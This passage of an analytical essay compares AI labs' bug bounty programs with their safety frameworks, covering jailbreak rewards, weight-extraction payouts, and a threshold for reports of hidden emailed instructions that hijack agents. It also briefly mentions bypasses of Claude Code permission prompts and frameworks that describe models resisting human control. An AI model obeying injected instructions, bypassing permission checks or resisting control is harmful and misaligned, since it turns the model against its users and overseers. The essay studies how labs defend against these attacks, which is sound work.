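The closest match is at Anthropic, which announced its 2025 bounty as part of its work on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of protections that its framework requires for more dangerous models. Its safeguards plan includes a bounty with "substantial rewards" among the measures that meet the standard. For biological misuse, Anthropic's framework and payments therefore both support the inference that it regards some users as potential attackers and the public as their victims.

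OpenAI's biology program also matches its framework. The framework treats hacking as a major danger too, but OpenAI's public programs exclude jailbreaks that help with hacking. OpenAI says it occasionally runs private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, so one of those could cover hacking.

The mismatch is greatest at Google. Its AI reward program focuses mainly on attacks on customers' accounts and data, while the framework from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, describes models that resist human control and attackers who use a model to build weapons. This is most likely because separate teams wrote the two documents for different purposes. Google can test for biological misuse before it releases a model and hire specialists to attack the safeguards, without inviting the public to try.

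The frameworks also omit dangers that the bounties cover. For example, security teams take a leak of a few customers' emails seriously, but it is far too small for a framework about catastrophes. A reader who wants a lab's whole threat model needs to read both, and even then may find little about moderate harms such as bad medical advice.

No lab in the table has a bounty aimed at automated AI research. A bounty needs something that an outsider can find, submit and prove. The danger of automated research is that AI development could become too fast for people to control, and no single prompt or output would demonstrate that.

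### Other explanations for the rules

Some rewards reflect the market price of a finding. Criminals and governments buy software exploits, so a lab may have to pay more for an exploit than for a jailbreak that hobbyists would post online for free. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

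An outside buyer's prices help test this explanation. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists bounties of $15,000 for extracting a model's weights or architecture but only $500 to $1,000 for getting around its guardrails. The models belong to other companies, so 0DIN isn't protecting its own weights. The gap probably reflects, at least in part, how rare and difficult weight extraction is.

Google's bounties are further evidence that payment doesn't reflect the value of an asset. According to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, reporting a flaw that allows model theft earns up to $5,000, the same as reporting one that helps someone carry out a phishing attack. Google is unlikely to consider these equally serious. It may expect few outsiders to find a way to steal a model, or it may rely on its own staff to look for such flaws.

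The work of checking reports can also lead a lab to restrict a program. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google has rewarded reports of these ordinary software flaws for years and clearly still wants to fix them. A lab could similarly exclude jailbreaks from a program from the start because it worries about a surge of bad reports.

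In November, OpenAI instead raised its security rewards and added a bonus for high-quality reports. A report with a reliable demonstration saves engineers time. Anthropic requires researchers to send a working demonstration, and may close theoretical or false reports from automated scanners or AI without paying for them.

Such requirements can exclude dangerous failures. OpenAI's safety program accepts a report of a hidden instruction that hijacks someone's agent only if the instruction works at least half the time. Suppose an instruction works 10% of the time and an attacker emails it to 1,000 people whose agents all read it. About 100 agents would obey the attacker, but the flaw wouldn't meet the threshold. The 50% rule makes sense for saving reviewers' time, but it would be a poor measure of what OpenAI fears.

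Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. These rules would be hard to apply to jailbreaks, because reviewers may not know whether two prompts exploit the same weakness. Rules about duplicates can also reduce payments for problems a lab is already working on. Anthropic warns that it is already developing a broader fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it will probably close many reports of them as duplicates.

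Labs exclude some attacks from their bounties because inviting people to test them would be dangerous. Anthropic's security bounty excludes physical break-ins and attacks that involve an insider. A bounty for insider attacks would reward strangers for bribing employees, so the exclusion doesn't show that Anthropic is unconcerned about bribery. The biology programs require an application partly for the same reason, since an open program would encourage many people to try to get weapons advice from a model.

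Legal exposure could also shape bounty rules, if labs fear that acknowledging a jailbreak report will help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that liability shaped its bounty rules. Researchers also face legal uncertainty. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its security policy in good faith, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so someone who finds a jailbreak may not know whether the promise applies.

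Anthropic restricts disclosure in its biology program but lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Public pressure may explain the difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open cyber channel to the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the severity of the risk. This is plausible, although publishing a biology jailbreak could also do more damage than publishing a cyber one if the fix were incomplete.

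A reader can allow for these explanations by asking how much more likely a rule would be if the lab took the threat seriously than if it didn't. Suppose 80% of labs that take jailbreaks seriously exclude them from their security bounties, and so do 90% of labs that don't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a lab was serious should lower that estimate only to 47% after seeing the exclusion. Now suppose 30% of serious labs pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, but only 2% of the others do. Seeing that reward should raise the estimate from 50% to 94%. These percentages are invented, but a large reward is probably stronger evidence than an exclusion in practice too, because a lab can have many reasons to leave something out of a bounty and few reasons to pay $50,000 for a failure that doesn't worry it.
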